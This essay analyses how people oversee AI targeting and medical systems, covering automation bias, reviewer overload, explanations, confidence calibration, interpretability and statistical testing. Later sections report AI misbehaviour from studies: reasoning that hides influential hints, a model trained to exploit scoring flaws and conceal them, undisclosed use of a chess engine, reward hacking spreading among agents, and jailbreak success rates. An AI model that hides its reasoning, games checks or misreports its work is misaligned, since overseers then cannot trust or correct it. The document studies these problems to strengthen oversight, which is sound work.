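In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, while the ship's data showed it climbing.

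During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles, and its crews did not correct the error. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

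Teaching crews to distrust the machine might have saved the three airmen, but it would have made a mistake like the one on the Vincennes more likely. The West Point results suggest that the two problems need separate remedies, since the cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did but rejected good advice just as often. Both crews needed a quick check that did not depend on the conclusion they had already reached, such as reading the altitude again on the Vincennes.

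### Who sets the pace

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time pressure inherent in a situation from pressure that commanders create. The crew of the Vincennes believed an attack was minutes away, and no staffing plan could have given them an hour to decide. Nuclear warning also involves inherent time pressure, because a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive.

Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI will give leaders more time by detecting a launch sooner, as some people hope. Even a very accurate system might occasionally report an attack that isn't happening, and the consequences would be so grave that people would have to verify every alarm. Verifying them could use up the minutes the software had saved.

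In Gaza, by their account, much of the pressure came from commanders. An anonymous source said of the staff who approved targets, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Hill and Gerras (2026) quote another officer, who described spending 20 seconds on each target and doing "dozens of them every day". At that pace, sixty targets would take 20 minutes. An eight-hour shift would have allowed eight minutes for each. If the quotation is accurate and the officer had no other duties, the number of targets did not force such short reviews.

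Even in an urgent campaign, not every decision is urgent. Delaying a strike on a fixed building, like the school in Minab, by an hour to check the target would usually do little harm to the campaign.

Giving people more time does not reliably prevent automation bias. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with a working AI tool. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The tool improved accuracy overall, but in 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer in line with the tool's. The time limit did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger, and the experts relied more on the tool. Earlier studies found mixed results on whether time pressure increases reliance on automation.

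### The case for taking people out

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, argue that keeping a person involved in each decision will fail in high-intensity war. They compare the overseer to Lucy in the sitcom *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates on an accelerating conveyor belt and stuffs them into her hat when she can't keep up. Her supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and so orders the belt to go faster.

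Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to cope in several ways. An officer might bundle decisions, such as approving 40 strikes as a single package, and so lose track of what the package contains. Officers might also accept recommendations without following the required checks, or change the software's settings without permission so that it shows them less information or handles more cases by itself. Each of these clears the queue while the organisation still reports that a human is in the loop. Hill and Gerras conclude that AI systems which make lethal decisions without human intervention are probably inevitable.

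Their description of overload is plausible, and civilian developers report something similar. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of AI agents that ask for confirmation, because users get used to the prompts and stop reading them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem oversight saturation and warns that it can develop unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

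Hill and Gerras's conclusion is weaker because they support it with reasoning and the Lavender quotations, not with a trial of overloaded officers, and because they assume that nobody can slow the flow of targets. That may be true when hundreds of drones attack at once, but it was not true of most fixed targets in Iran. Removing the reviewer also does not correct the machine's errors. If Lavender was wrong in 10% of cases, faster approval would have meant more wrongful strikes per day.

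### What reduces the bias

Training is the most common remedy, and the evidence for it is mixed. The cadets did better than the public, perhaps because of their education, but 20 hours of instruction did not stop the doctors in Pakistan from following planted errors. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a brief introduction to AI could backfire, since people with a modest background in it switched most. But they did not assign anyone to a course, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

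Asking people to record their own judgement before they see the machine's has better support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), in a summary of research on automation bias, lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. It does not eliminate the problem, because everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first and some still gave up a correct answer. It also takes time. An analyst who needs 15 minutes to form a view and five more to compare it with the software's cannot do this in a 20-second review.

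Warnings about particular cases can help too. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them on 72 doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice was deliberately wrong in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The method depends on the other models detecting the error. They may easily detect one that a researcher has planted but miss one caused by a knowledge gap or outdated source that all the models share.

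Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also suggests moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, and adding friction to keep them engaged. These proposals are reasonable, but neither paper tests whether they help people catch more errors.

Organisations can also reduce the number of cases that reach a person. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft has argued for sending reviewers only the actions that are uncertain or have a high impact. If a tenth of 1,000 recommendations qualify, five people can spend 20 minutes on each recommendation. However, the software may assign high confidence to a wrong recommendation, and then nobody sees the error. For lethal force, this approach can set the order of review, but people should still review every case.

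### Setting a limit on cases

A cap on cases per hour deals with overload directly, though nobody appears to have tested one in a trial. The main argument for a cap is that a person with 20 seconds per case cannot open the source reports, whatever their training. The doctors who had 12 minutes per case still followed bad advice, so a cap alone is not enough. Reviewers could also approve each case at once and wait for the next, so the cap should come with a requirement to record an independent judgement.

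To set the cap, an organisation can time careful reviewers on a sample of real cases before they see the AI's answer. The time within which they finish nine cases out of ten is a safer basis than the average, because difficult cases take longest and are often those where review matters most. If that time is 20 minutes, ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day reviewing can handle 180 cases.

A system that produces 1,000 recommendations would then leave 820 unreviewed. The organisation can add 46 reviewers, have the software propose fewer cases, or let the rest wait. If waiting is safe, an unreviewed recommendation should never take effect by default, and commanders should not judge reviewers by how many they approve. A cap cannot help where waiting is dangerous, so the organisation has to rely on limits set beforehand.

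## What explanations and interpretability can reveal about a single decision

A reviewer with 20 minutes for a case can open the source reports, but may also want to know how the AI system reached its answer. Suppose a system receives a satellite image and a database entry, and labels a walled compound "military storage site, 92% confidence". The compound is now a clinic. The mistake could have several causes:

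- The system learned a shortcut. Most walled yards with trucks in its training images were bases, so it treats any such yard as military.
- Cloud hides half of the compound in the image.
- The database entry is out of date and still lists a depot.
- Nobody gave the system the local records that name the clinic.

The overseer may see an explanation alongside the model's label, a confidence score, or the reasoning a language model wrote before answering. Specialists can also examine the model's internal computation, which is the aim of interpretability research. Any of these helps oversight only if it helps the overseer tell wrong labels from right ones. An explanation that makes every label more convincing only leads the overseer to agree with the model more often, including when the model is wrong.

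### Highlighted regions and written reasons

The most common explanation of an image label is a heatmap, which highlights the regions that influenced the output. One way to make a heatmap is to cover a small patch of the image, run the system again and record how far the score for the label "military" falls. The software repeats this for every patch and colours the patches that mattered most. This takes 196 runs for a 14-by-14 grid, but it doesn't require access to the system's internals. Another common method, Grad-CAM, works backwards through the network and is faster, but it does require that access.

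For the compound, the heatmap might highlight the trucks. An analyst who knows they belong to a water company could then reject the label. But the heatmap shows only where the evidence was, so it would look much the same whether the system had recognised military markings on the trucks or merely counted them.

Most of the evidence on whether heatmaps help comes from medicine. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged or used explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians agreed with the AI 86%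 of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases.

In one of the more rigorous studies in the review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from the heatmap was too small to distinguish from chance, and 31% of the changes surgeons made because of it were wrong.

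*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* reports a larger experiment, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. They were right 78% of the time after a correct AI suggestion and wrong 72% of the time after an incorrect one. Some of them also had heatmaps, with or without numerical details. According to Ud Din and colleagues, neither version reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions. The radiologists consulted the heatmaps often, so inattention doesn't explain the result. A faulty heatmap algorithm doesn't explain it either, because the researchers designed the explanations by hand.

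Language models can explain their outputs in prose, which is easier to read but can also mislead. In a study led from the US Army Research Laboratory, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted things such as whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and most also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. None of the explanations made people more accurate, but people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

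More detail can also raise accuracy while making people worse at catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. The system combined photographs with technical specifications, and some participants also saw its separate conclusion from each source.

When the two conclusions agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but lowered the share of wrong outputs that people caught from 37.5% to 25.0%. In 100 such cases, 75 with correct recommendations and 25 with wrong ones, people would accept about seven more of the correct recommendations and catch about three fewer of the wrong ones. Their accuracy would improve by about four percentage points, but they would be worse at catching errors, which is an overseer's job.

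Participants had no good reason to be reassured by the agreement, because both conclusions came from the same model and the researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its conclusions matched. When the conclusions conflicted, showing the conflict did not change what people did. An officer who sees "imagery: military" beside "intercepts: military" could be falsely reassured in the same way if one model produced both.

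### Explanations that people can check

Explanations seem to help more when the reader can verify them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from a law school admission test and ChatGPT-5's answers, 60% of which were correct. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer found the correct one 27.5% of the time, while those who also saw its written reasoning did so 47.5% of the time. Those who saw the reasoning also accepted more of the AI's correct answers.

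The researchers also tested visual pattern puzzles, using a different model. On these puzzles, people who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the wrong answers, the lowest rate of any format, though the differences between formats could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment with similar puzzles, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

The results likely differ because a logic question contains everything needed to check each step of an argument. The compound is more like the visual puzzle, because an analyst can confirm that it has a wall and trucks but can't tell from the image whether these make it military. The logic result also comes from only 20 people per format, and even the best group missed more than half of the errors.

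Heatmaps and similar aids sometimes improve medical decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that explanations raised 76 dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to finding disease and ruling it out, from 79.9% to 82.7%. But only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse. The average also combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so it could rise without anyone catching more of the AI's errors.

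Ud Din and colleagues found more promising results for explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives. In one small study, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. In another, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. For the compound, the software could show the five most similar buildings whose use analysts had already confirmed. If two were clinics, the officer would have a concrete reason to ask for another photograph.

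### Confidence scores

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that nine in ten of the labels given at 90% are correct. To measure this, researchers sort the outputs into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over groups of (outputs in the group ÷ all outputs) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a system labels 100 buildings. It labels 60 with 90% confidence and gets 48 of them (80%) right. It labels the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 of them (60%) right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06, so confidence and accuracy differ by six percentage points on average.

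A well-calibrated confidence score does not necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. A system that labels 80% of buildings correctly could attach "80%" to every label. Its calibration error would be zero, but the score would not help an overseer find the 20 wrong labels in every 100.

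Scores can also have the opposite fault, where the numbers are too high but still rank cases usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it did settle. An overseer could use scores like these to decide which cases to check first, but not which to leave unchecked.

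Calibration can also get much worse when conditions change. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures. In a comparison on two of the datasets, the calibration error was about 0.02 on clean images. Under heavy simulated cloud, it rose to 0.25 for models trained on everyday photographs and to 0.44 for models trained on satellite or aerial images. At the most severe cloud level, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models stayed so confident that a rule for withholding doubtful labels would have withheld almost none.

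This is a serious problem for the proposal to send people only the cases a system marks as uncertain. If cloud covers half the compound, the 92% score may come from a system that is usually wrong on such images. Lehmann and colleagues tried several standard corrections, and none fully solved the problem. One roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. They also searched 152 papers on satellite-image models, and none reported a measure of calibration. A check for cloud that doesn't depend on the model's confidence would be a simpler safeguard.

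Language models can give a confidence level in words or numbers when asked. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested this with 200 multiple-choice questions. Two models scored better than the human tester, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

Searching through files is a harder test and closer to intelligence work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six leading models 41 questions about a fictional set of financial documents. The models were right 83% to 89% of the time when given only the relevant documents, and 68% to 81% of the time when those documents were mixed with irrelevant ones. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether their answers were right or wrong, and warns that some of the conclusions depend on how the software graded answers.

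Establishing what a system's confidence score means takes many cases with known answers, gathered under the conditions in which people will use the system. For example, an air force that doesn't investigate what was inside the buildings it struck may be unable to discover that its system was right only 60% of the time when the score was 92%.

### The reasoning a language model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. For the compound, a model might cite the wall, the trucks and a single guarded gate, and conclude that the site is military. The model generates this reasoning in the same way as any other text, so it may leave out whatever drove the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model decided.

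To test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers give it a multiple-choice question with a misleading hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model answers C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models often fail to acknowledge such hints, and it reports the same problem across many families of models. Models were less likely to acknowledge hints involving social pressure, such as a user's opinion, than hints involving rule-breaking.

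The measured rate at which the reasoning in that study omitted the hint depends on the grading method. Another language model judged that 69.7% of the reasoning acknowledged the hint, while a second automated method put the figure at 82.6%, so the omission rate was about 30% or 17%. The two methods disagreed mostly on hints where a passing mention might or might not count as an acknowledgement.

Users often see only the final answer, which can leave out more than the reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 openly available models gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning referred to the hint but the final answer did not. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The models might have given some of these wrong answers without the hint, so the study doesn't prove that the hint caused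 every one. Even so, an overseer who sees only the final answer may miss information that the reasoning contains.

The full reasoning typically runs to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A reviewer would need around 12 minutes to read 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 words. That would take up more than half of a 20-minute review and leave less time for the source reports.

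A quicker check is to change a suspicious input and ask again. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation that was too hard for it and told it that a person had worked out the answer as 4. The model wrote out plausible steps that led to 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its steps to reach the new number. On an easier problem, it got the right answer whatever the person suggested.

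An analyst could do the same with the compound by removing the database entry and running the model again on the image alone. If the label changes from "military" to "unclear", the model was relying heavily on the entry, even if the entry didn't appear in its reasoning. If the label stays the same, the entry may still have contributed, because the image could have been enough to produce the label by itself.

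### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability methods examine the numbers a model computes, called activations, instead of relying on the model's own account of its decision. The most basic tool is a probe, a simple formula that uses the activations to predict the answer to some question, such as whether the model's output is correct. Researchers fit the formula to activations recorded on many examples where they already know the answer. Applying it to a new case takes a fraction of a second but requires access to the model's internals.

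*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used this kind of analysis to study overconfidence. The models' activations contained a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer was correct, but their stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. When the researchers adjusted the activations to bring stated confidence closer to this signal, calibration improved in every model they evaluated.

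For the compound, a probe might therefore indicate a 55% chance that the label is right when the model's output gives 92%. This gap could be very useful to an overseer because it would flag the case for checking. But a probe measures only what its builders chose to measure, and one trained on clear images may fail on cloudy ones. It also doesn't explain why the label might be wrong.

A sparse autoencoder gives a broader view. Individual units in a neural network usually respond to many unrelated things, so reading them one by one reveals little. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a short list of "features" from a very large dictionary. Researchers name each feature by looking at the examples that activate it most strongly. For the compound, the list might include "trucks", "perimeter wall" and "supply depot". The list shows which concepts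 are active, but not which of them led to the model's label.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs try to trace those causes. Lindsey and colleagues made them for Claude 3.5 Haiku in five steps:

1. Build a substitute for parts of the model out of features that people can interpret. Their substitute had 30 million features.
2. Run it on one prompt and record which features become active.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributed to other features and to the next word, and discard the weak links.
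4. Group related features and label the groups by hand.
5. Test the result on the original model, by suppressing or swapping features and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step.

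A graph also exposed the false working in the hard calculation. The model needed a number to multiply by 5, and the graph showed that it got 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer of 4. The written steps did not reveal this. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds on this approach by tracing selected parts of a model's reasoning and looking for mismatches between the internal computation and the text.

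However, Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for just about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly. The graphs also don't show why the model attended to one part of its input over another. In the calculation, for example, they showed how the model used the suggested answer but not why it attended to that answer.

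Computing time is a smaller obstacle. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced features in two image generators, and each graph took an average of 46 minutes for one and 23 minutes for the other on a single A100 chip. If tracing a building's label also took 46 minutes, about 11 chips running continuously could handle 340 targets a day, the average rate of American strikes early in the Iran war. An armed force can afford that. But the models that label buildings are different from image generators, and in a language model each graph usually explains one word of output. A full target report would need many graphs, and someone would have to interpret them.

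Researchers have made progress on automating the interpretation of attribution graphs. *ADAG* (2026) automatically describes groups of features, and its tests on the small model Llama 3.1 8B included cases of harmful medical advice. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used language models for the grouping and labelling that people previously did by hand, but checked the results against only 15 reference graphs from one model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) worked only on two-step factual questions like the one about Dallas, also with one small model. None of these methods is close to making a graph of a targeting decision readable within a 20-minute review.

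### What each method would show about the compound

The table sets each possible cause of the wrong label against the evidence that an overseer might have.

| Cause of the wrong label | Heatmap | Confidence score | Chain of thought | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system treats any walled yard with trucks as military | Could show that the trucks mattered, but not that they are a poor sign | Probably high | May mention the trucks, or give a more respectable reason | A graph could link trucks to "military", if tracing succeeds |
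| Cloud hides half of the compound | Could show reliance on the visible half | Should be low, but may stay high | May not mention the cloud | A probe might signal doubt, if its builders included cloudy images |
| The database entry is out of date | Nothing, since it covers only the image | Probably high | May repeat the entry as fact | A graph could show that the entry mattered, but not that it is false |
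| Nobody supplied the records naming the clinic | Nothing | Probably high | Nothing, unless the model remarks on the gap | Nothing |

The shortcut is a fault in the model that a better model would avoid, but even a perfect model could repeat an error in its data, such as the outdated entry. An interpretability researcher might trace the model's path from "listed as a depot" to "military storage site" and find nothing wrong, because the inference is reasonable. If a model had relied on the outdated database label for the school in Minab, interpretability tools could at most have shown a similarly reasonable inference from that label.

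Training data can contain errors. If annotators had wrongly labelled dozens of clinics as bases, the model would learn to repeat their mistake. A graph might reveal that the model associates ambulances with the military, which an expert would find suspicious. But someone would still need outside knowledge to recognise the association as false, because within the model it would look like any other learned association.

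Knowing that an answer depended on a particular record is still useful, because the analyst then knows what to check. A much simpler way to find this out is to attach a "receipt" to every claim an AI system makes, as Sánchez proposes. The receipt links to the specific document that supports the claim. It doesn't explain why the model reached its answer, but the person who signs can check it without access to the model. For the compound, the receipt would lead to the database entry, whose date would show that nobody had confirmed it for years.

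Receipts can also fail. Sánchez describes an incident where a model combined accurate figures with invented explanations, so having the surrounding software log which documents the model opened is safer than relying on the model's own list. But a log can't show a document that nobody supplied, so someone would need information from outside the file to discover the clinic, as with the warehouse.

### Auditing a model before release

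Interpretability is better suited to auditing a model's general tendencies before release. Lindsey and colleagues demonstrated such an audit on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the software that scores answers during training. Those researchers had also penalised the model for mentioning the flaws, so asking it about them would not have worked.

The audit found a feature for the scoring flaws that was active in all 100 conversations the team tested, but in only one of 100 when the same short texts appeared without the conversation format. One symptom of the hidden goal was an unrequested verse about the poem the model had just written. Suppressing the related features cut the probability of this verse from about 48% to about 12%, which is evidence that the features helped cause the behaviour.

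A laboratory can do this because it has full access to the model, specialists and perhaps weeks to work. It can also choose its prompts. If three-quarters of them yield no insight, the auditors can try others, and a few revealing cases may be enough to expose a bad tendency. An overseer can't choose which decision to explain, so the method doesn't help if the compound falls among the three-quarters. A customer using a commercial model also often has no access to its internals.

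The two also need answers to different questions. An audit might establish that a model has no hidden goal, but a model without one can still mistake a clinic for a depot. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for could also miss a problem. Lindsey and colleagues knew about the planted goal before they searched for it, and they acknowledge that their false-working example was similarly easy because they had a clear guess in advance.

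## Testing the AI system before relying on it

A test is more useful than an explanation for finding out how often a system mistakes clinics for depots. Testers give the system cases with known answers and count its mistakes, which they can do without understanding the model's internals.

A count of the system's errors helps an overseer only if it shows how often the system is wrong on the kind of case they will face, and in which conditions it is wrong too often to use. A single accuracy figure shows neither, so testers have to define the error that matters, build cases that match the conditions of use, and measure the error separately for each condition. They also have to test the system with bad input and deliberate attempts to deceive it, then set limits on its use based on the results.

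### Deciding what counts as an error

When an AI system classifies buildings as military or civilian, mistaking a clinic for a military building may get patients killed, while mistaking an enemy depot for a civilian building leaves the depot standing. An overall accuracy score counts both mistakes equally, so a cautious system and a dangerous one can both score 90%.

Testers need a precise definition of an error before they see any results. Otherwise, people can argue afterwards about whether a result was an error. For example, testers could define an error as the system labeling a building as military when civilians were using it on the day of the image. That definition is usable, though it leaves hard cases, such as a clinic with soldiers in the basement.

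In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's model Astra that a test would measure its ability to play chess. The model used a chess engine available on the computer in all 20 games and never mentioned this in its final output. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own reasoning, and it did not use the engine in any of five games. Whether the first 20 games were cheating depends on whether a model's ability includes its tools. The model's failure to mention the engine is some evidence of cheating, but a tester who wants to measure unaided play should specify that.

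### Building cases that match the conditions of use

In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, according to Air Force Times. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the figures to Defense One, blamed the training data. The system had been trained on images of a single missile taken at an angle by one sensor, and then had to find several missiles in images taken from almost overhead by another. Testing it on more images from the original sensor would not have exposed the problem.

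The mix of cases in the test matters as much as the images. Suppose a system labels 95% of military buildings and 95% of civilian buildings correctly, and the test contains equal numbers of each. An air force then runs it on a town with 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military. The system labels 95 of those as military, along with 495 of the 9,900 civilian buildings. About 84% of the buildings it labels as military are civilian, although its accuracy is still 95%.

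Testers also need correct answers from a source that the system doesn't use. If they had taken the answers from the Pentagon's target database before February 2026, a system that labelled the school in Minab as military would have been marked correct.

Testers can get realistic cases by running the system on live work without showing its output to anyone who makes decisions. Analysts work as usual, and testers later compare the system's labels with what investigators found. This is slow, but the cloud cover, the gaps in the files and the share of civilian buildings are all real.

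### Maven's accuracy in good and bad conditions

Testers should report results by condition because a system's accuracy can vary widely. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The comparison would be more useful with a figure for analysts in the same weather, since people also see less through snow and cloud. It also doesn't show which mistakes Maven made.

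An overall accuracy figure like 60% depends on how many difficult images the testers included. If a system is right 70% of the time in good weather and 30% in bad weather, it will score 60% on a test where a quarter of the images show bad weather. In a region where half the days have bad weather, the same system would be right only 50% of the time. An officer using it in bad weather needs to know that its accuracy in those conditions is 30%.

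Palantir and the Pentagon have changed Maven since these figures were recorded, including dozens of changes after the Minab strike. The figures also cover only the recognition of objects in images, not the ranking of targets or the summaries that Claude now writes. They are therefore not a reliable guide to how often Maven is wrong today, but they are a reason to ask for current figures, separated by weather, sensor and type of object.

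### Bad input and deliberate deception

Armies use camouflage, so tests with vehicles parked in the open will overstate what a targeting system can do. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works for massive offensives where targets aren't camouflaged.

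Testers can take a case that the system gets right and damage it in one way at a time. For the walled compound that is now a clinic, they could:

- cover half the image with simulated cloud
- remove the local records that name the clinic
- insert an old database entry that lists a depot
- add decoy military trucks to the yard
- plant a false report that the clinic has moved away

For each change, testers should decide beforehand what a reliable system would do. When half the compound is hidden, the right output may be "unclear". A confident label should then count as an error even if it is correct, because the system had too little evidence for it.

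Random tests are a poor guide to how a system will perform against an opponent who can choose the cases. A paint pattern that fools the system might appear in one image in 1,000 during testing, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every truck. Attackers can also keep trying. The security startup Gray Swan holds public competitions in which people try to trick models into breaking their safety rules. For the November 2026 round, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a success rate per attempt of 0.3% against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. Even at 0.3%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

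### How many cases without an error are enough

A test with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If a system is wrong with probability p on each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, testers set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

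If testers find no errors in n independent test cases, they can be 95% confident that the system's true error rate is no higher than 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, testers would have seen at least one error at least 95% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Independent cases without an error | Error rate could still be | Errors per 10,000 decisions at that rate |
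|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4,500 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The shortcut overstates the bound for very small tests, so the figure for five cases comes from the exact formula. That figure means that, after Hoang's five chess games, the model might still have used the engine almost half the time. The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one error among n cases, and to about 6.3/n with two.

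### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne, with less physician review as the number of patients grows. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

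If the physicians find no wrong prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, it could be about 0.6%. That may be acceptable here, because the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. It would not be acceptable for air strikes, because at 340 targets a day, the average early in the Iran war, the same rate would mean two wrong targets every day.

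Both bounds assume that the physicians notice every error. If they catch only 60% of errors, 100 patients provide only as much evidence as 60 would if every error were caught. The bound for 100 patients then rises from 3% to 5%, and the bound for 500 rises from 0.6% to 1%. Testing the system therefore includes measuring how many errors the physicians catch.

The bounds are also averages over everyone treated. Some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If one patient in 50 is pregnant, the first 500 include about ten pregnant patients. Even if the system makes no errors on those ten, its error rate for pregnant patients could still be as high as about 26%. A company could test the system on several hundred realistic cases of pregnant patients before launch, or send every pregnant patient's case to a physician.

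Nolla's contract with the state, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and grants relief from some rules without endorsing the product. It also requires Nolla to follow its testing and oversight protocols, bars it from disclaiming liability for harm, and lets state-vetted auditors receive data for statistical validation. An auditor could re-examine a sample of prescriptions without seeing the first physician's decisions, to estimate how many errors physicians miss.

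For a decision that can kill, an organisation might want an error rate below 1 in 10,000. Demonstrating that takes about 30,000 test cases without an error. Software can process those in hours, but people have to establish the right answer for each case. At 20 minutes per case, that takes 10,000 hours, or a month's work for about 63 people. Examples of rare events are also hard to collect. A military may not have 30,000 independently checked images of clinics in the country where it expects to fight.

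### Errors in clusters and changing conditions

The rule of three fails when errors come in groups. Say testers check 500 buildings in 20 towns, 25 in each, and every town has its own property register. If one register is out of date, the system may get many buildings in that town wrong. A common correction is to divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of cases in each group and r measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for independent cases to 1 for cases that are always right or wrong together.

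With 25 buildings per town and r at 0.2, the 500 buildings provide about as much information as 86 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.6% to about 3.5%. If the results within each town always match, the 500 buildings provide only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the bound is about 14%. Testing one building in each of 500 towns would be far more informative than testing more buildings in the same 20.

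Cheating can cluster among AI agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Some agents cheated by passing an automated check without doing the task properly. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Testing one agent alone would therefore give a poor estimate of how a team behaves, and so would testing many teams that start from the same shared record.

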